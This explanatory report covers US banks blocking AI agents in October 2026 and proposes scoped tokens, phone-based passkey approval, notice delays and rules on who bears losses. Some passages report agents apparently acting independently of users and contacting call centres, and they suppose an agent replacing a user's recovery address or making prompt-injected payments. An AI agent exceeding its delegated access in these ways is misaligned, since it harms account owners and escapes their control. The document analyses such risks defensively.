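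Other accounts of the same warning describe a lockout only as a risk. The National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514* quotes a passage saying that a customer who shares a password risks that the bank suspects a thief and "locks you out". TGRT Haber's *Bankalardan yapay zekâ alarmı! Tüm sorumluluk müşteride* also says a lockout could happen if the bank's systems find the access suspicious. A spokesperson confirmed that the bank's email, titled "Protecting your finances in the AI World", is genuine. The email asks customers not to give their usernames and passwords to outside services.

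TechRadar probably turned a warning about possible lockouts into a report of actual ones. Such lockouts are plausible because banks block payments they consider suspicious, and a customer might not know that her agent was the cause. But the report should not count as evidence that Bank of America customers have lost access to their accounts.

### What the banks did in October 2026

The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) compares the measures that four large US institutions announced between 13 and 20 October.

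| Institution | Measure | What customers may still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let outside agents log in with customers' credentials | Share read-only data, such as balances, through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Share read-only data, with new connections for agents in development |
| Citigroup | Does not let outside agents log in or transact on its platforms | Share limited read-only data through certain providers |
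| Wells Fargo | Does not block agents outright, but may limit or end their access at any time | Use an agent at their own risk, under terms in force since 24 November |

Some companies outside banking have also shut agents out. Amazon uses technical blocks against Muse, and Delta and Yelp have barred agents. United Airlines has stopped unauthorised agents from booking flights, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026).

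In *Scoop*, an Axios report of 22 October, Mills (2026) wrote that major banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts. In most cases, the customer had given the agent a login, which breaks most banks' rules even with the customer's consent. Mills' unnamed sources also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, but did not say how many accounts were involved. Reuters separately confirmed that banks were blocking agents, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claim about independent actions came only from Axios.

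Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, though its spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The bank may be blocking agents as a precaution, or the spokesperson may not have counted agents that customers sent themselves as "rogue". Given the denial, Mills' more alarming findings can't be assumed to apply to every bank she names.

The calls to call centres matter because support staff can often restore access to an account. An agent with a telephone service, such as Instinct, could ask a bank employee to replace a phone number or send a new password. This is only a possibility, because Mills does not report what the agents asked for. A bank that blocks agents on its website still needs an equally strict identity check on the telephone.

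Schwab has published the only figure for blocked attempts by agents. IBTimes UK quotes its chief executive, Rick Wurster, as putting the weekly number in the "tens and twenties". The National Law Review takes this to mean 10 to 20, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* gives it as dozens. Either number is small for a large brokerage. Wurster thinks this is because people don't yet use agents much for their finances, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*. But the figure includes only the agents that Schwab recognised, not any that passed for customers.

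### Blocking agents or letting customers delegate

The security argument for blocking agents is that an agent with the customer's password gets all her permissions, and its actions aren't recorded separately from hers. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer authorised them. Fraudsters can also pose as helpful agents to collect passwords.

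Sharing credentials with an agent defeats multi-factor authentication (a login with at least two kinds of proof) if the agent can see the customer's text messages, as Joan's can, or if the customer passes every code on to it. The National Law Review goes further and argues that shared credentials defeat this protection by design. That is too strong as a general claim, because an agent that can't read the code on the customer's phone still can't get past the login page.

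Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could automatically move a customer's spare money to wherever it earns the most. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has warned that balances could move from checking accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate puts the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving spare cash, and Schwab has launched an AI assistant called Charley. The security concerns may still be valid, but customers have reason to ask whether a bank is blocking agents to protect their money or to keep their deposits.

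In a post quoted by The Blaze, the investor David Sacks argued that most of the activity Axios described was customers sharing logins with agents so the agents could act for them, and that these cases were "in no way cyberattacks". He wants banks to support agents that users direct, and considers read-only access a sensible step for now. He cited American Express as a model because users can connect it to Muse with permissions they can limit and withdraw. Full access with a user's credentials, he wrote, carries a different kind of risk and needs more care.

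Mills largely agrees with him about the facts. She told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026) that "in a lot of cases" customers had given an agent their username or password. Sacks's distinction helps decide who is at fault, but a bank can't easily apply it during a login, because an invited agent and an intruder may send the same password. It also doesn't cover an agent that has permission to enter the account but does more there than the user wanted.

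Customers have a fair claim to choose who helps them with their money. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, an opinion article, opposes a complete ban on agents because banks would then decide which services their customers may use. Its writer would still want an agent to ask every time before moving money. There is demand for such help, at least among heavy AI users, 37% of whom already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances, according to PYMNTS.

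Banks seem justified in blocking logins with shared passwords while they can't tell agents from thieves, particularly where money can leave the account. The block is much harder to justify if the bank offers customers no other way to use an agent. People who want the help will then keep sharing passwords, and their agents will have more reason to avoid detection.

### A separate token for the agent

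The provider can give the agent its own access token instead of letting it use the customer's password, using the same technique as for any other connector. The main advantage for the provider is that its servers can identify the agent, record its actions and block anything outside the token's scope.

| | Agent uses Joan's password | Agent uses its own token |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider records | A login by Joan | A request from a particular agent on Joan's behalf |
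| What the agent can open | Almost everything Joan can | Only the listed operations |
| Credential changes | Possible unless the provider asks for further proof | Impossible through the token if its scope leaves them out |
| Response to suspicious activity | Often a block on Joan's login | Cancellation of the token, while Joan's login still works |
| How Joan ends the access | She changes her password and closes open sessions | She cancels the token |

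Lockouts depend mostly on how the provider responds to suspicious activity. If Joan's agent has its own token, fraud software can block the agent while her password keeps working on her phone. A mistaken block then leaves only one task unfinished. The provider's software has to treat the token and the password separately, because a rule that blocks the whole account whenever any token looks suspicious would still lock Joan out.

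A token does not stop a reset that begins outside the connection, on the provider's public login page, so the provider also has to protect the recovery procedure.

Citi lets customers share limited, read-only data through approved open banking providers, which are companies that pass on financial data with the customer's permission. Schwab plans connections that let agents retrieve balances and do research but not move money. It will use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. MCP does not make a connection read-only by itself, as IBTimes UK explains, so the protection will come from the permissions Schwab applies.

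Agent companies are also adding read-only connections. Google's Gemini has one for analysing spending through Google Wallet, and Anthropic launched a similar tool in November, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Read-only access is usually safer at a bank than at a mail provider, because a list of balances and payments doesn't help anyone reset another account. If the bank sends security codes to its message centre, it would need to exclude the message centre from the token's scope.

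Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. This could reduce false alarms, because providers would no longer have to guess from click speed. But such a label protects an account less than a token does, because a malicious program could claim to be Muse unless the provider can verify the claim, and an agent that identifies itself truthfully may still have the customer's password. Some providers may also use the label to turn agents away, which would discourage agents from identifying themselves.

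In the United States, how widely such tokens become available may depend on a dispute over bank data sharing. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule that required banks to share account data for free through interfaces for other software. It was meant to replace "screen scraping", in which a program logs in with the customer's password and copies what it finds. Banking groups sued, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect.

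The CFPB sent a revised proposal for government review in August 2026. Open questions include whether banks may charge fees and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. The National Law Review predicts that a rule allowing reasonable fees would give banks a reason to admit agents through such interfaces. High fees could push small agent companies back to using passwords.

### Proof from a device the agent doesn't control

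Re-authentication protects a credential only if the agent can't supply the proof of identity itself. A password that a credential broker can fill in therefore offers no protection, and neither does a code sent to a mailbox the agent reads.

A passkey on Joan's phone is a better choice. The proposed sequence below shows how a shop could use one when her agent submits a new password.

1. The shop's server stores the request without carrying it out and creates a random challenge that is valid only for this change.

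2. It sends the challenge to the shop's app on Joan's phone, with a description such as "Replace your password".

3. Joan reads the description. If she agrees, she uses her fingerprint, and the phone signs the challenge.

4. The server checks the signature and then replaces the password. If she refuses or doesn't answer within a few minutes, it deletes the request.

Because the server ties the challenge to one stored change, the agent can't use Joan's approval of a new password to replace her recovery address. The shop writes the description, so neither the agent nor a stranger's text can alter it. This check works much like a confirmation gate in the agent's software, but it also protects against an agent without one and a thief who uses no agent.

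Joan's laptop is a poor place for this check. A synced passkey may work there too, and many laptops accept a PIN instead of a fingerprint. An agent that records keyboard input could have captured her PIN and might be able to enter it. The shop could avoid this by accepting approval only from its app on a phone that Joan has registered.

Stricter checks do more harm to people who have lost their phones. A provider that always demands the registered phone would permanently lock out some rightful users. It can instead require the phone from users who still have it and offer everyone else a slower procedure that gives the real owner time to object.

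### Notice, delay and a way back

A provider can notify the owner when someone requests a change. When a recovery address changes, it has to send the notice to the old address, since whoever made the change may control the new one. But an agent with full access to Joan's old mailbox could delete or archive the message before she sees it, so the provider should also notify her phone, ideally through its own app.

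A notice is most useful if it arrives before the change takes effect, because Joan can then stop the change instead of having to repair it. If she has the same chance *p* of noticing the message each day, independent of the other days, and the provider waits *n* days before making the change, the probability that she notices in time is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Waiting period | Joan has a 30% chance of noticing each day | She has a 5% chance each day |
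|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30% | 5% |
| 3 days | 66% | 14% |
| 7 days | 92% | 30% |
| 14 days | 99% | 51% |
| 30 days | More than 99.9% | 79% |

These rates are invented, and real people check their messages less predictably. Someone who misses a message on the first day often never opens it. Still, the calculation shows that a week is long enough for a channel the user checks often, but even a month may be too short for an old mailbox she has almost forgotten. Sending the notice to a second channel can therefore help more than adding another week.

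A waiting period delays impostors, but it also delays users who really have moved to a new email address. If it applied to ordinary password resets, it would lock out everyone who had forgotten a password. Delays are better suited to changes to recovery details, which are rarely urgent. For a password reset, the provider could ask for proof from a registered phone and delay only users who can't give it.

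A user can miss even a good notice, for example while in hospital, so the provider can keep the old recovery details working for some time after a change. Suppose Joan's agent replaces the recovery address on her shop account with its own while she is away. The shop waits a week before adopting the new address, then accepts the old one for another month, but only to reverse the change. Joan finds the notice three weeks later and restores her address without calling customer support.

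This protection can also work against her. If Joan changes her recovery address because a thief is in her old mailbox, he can read the notice and reverse the change. The provider needs a rule for such conflicts, and it could let the person with the stronger proof decide. As soon as Joan approved the change on a phone she has used for years, a thief with access only to the old mailbox could no longer reverse it.

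Providers' staff also need a procedure for handling mistakes. According to Mills, banks are planning for the "day after" an incident with agents, so that they can quickly secure accounts or restore customers' access. These two aims conflict if the customer and the agent share a password. To remove the agent, the bank has to cancel the password and end the sessions, then help the customer set up new credentials that the agent doesn't receive.

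### Who bears the loss

Several banks have rewritten their contracts to make customers responsible for what their agents do. Wells Fargo treats every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. From 1 January 2027, Chase's terms will treat everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Citi holds customers responsible for what third-party agents do with the access customers give them, which TechRadar says includes mistakes and the results of hacking. EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* reports similar warnings from Citizens and Ally. PNC's new terms forbid transactions by outside agents unless the bank specifically permits them.

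Bank of America warns customers that they are responsible for activity that results from sharing a login. It is also working with agent developers on rules for who pays when an agent makes an unintended payment. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

US law gives customers some protection that a bank's contract can't remove, but press reports disagree about how much. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* describes a refund under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act as highly unlikely, because the customer handed over the login voluntarily. BTC-ECHO's *Warnung vor der KI-Falle* says that sharing a password does not necessarily end every claim under the Act.

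Regulation E, which implements the Act, supports part of each view. It generally does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. So if Joan gives her agent her bank login to check a balance and it pays someone $400, she will probably struggle to get a refund from the bank. She has a stronger claim if a thief steals the login from the agent's company and makes the payment, because she didn't give the thief the login.

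It is uncertain how courts would apply the rule to an agent, because the rule was written for people and an agent is software run by a company. Regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. Prompt injection is particularly difficult because a stranger chose the payment, even though the customer chose the agent that made it.

A user who stops using an agent should tell her bank in writing and change her password. The National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name when they receive such a message, and to be able to replace credentials and reset registered devices on request. These rules cover money in financial accounts, so they give Joan no comparable claim for a mailbox she can't open or a shop account that now sends its reset links to her agent.
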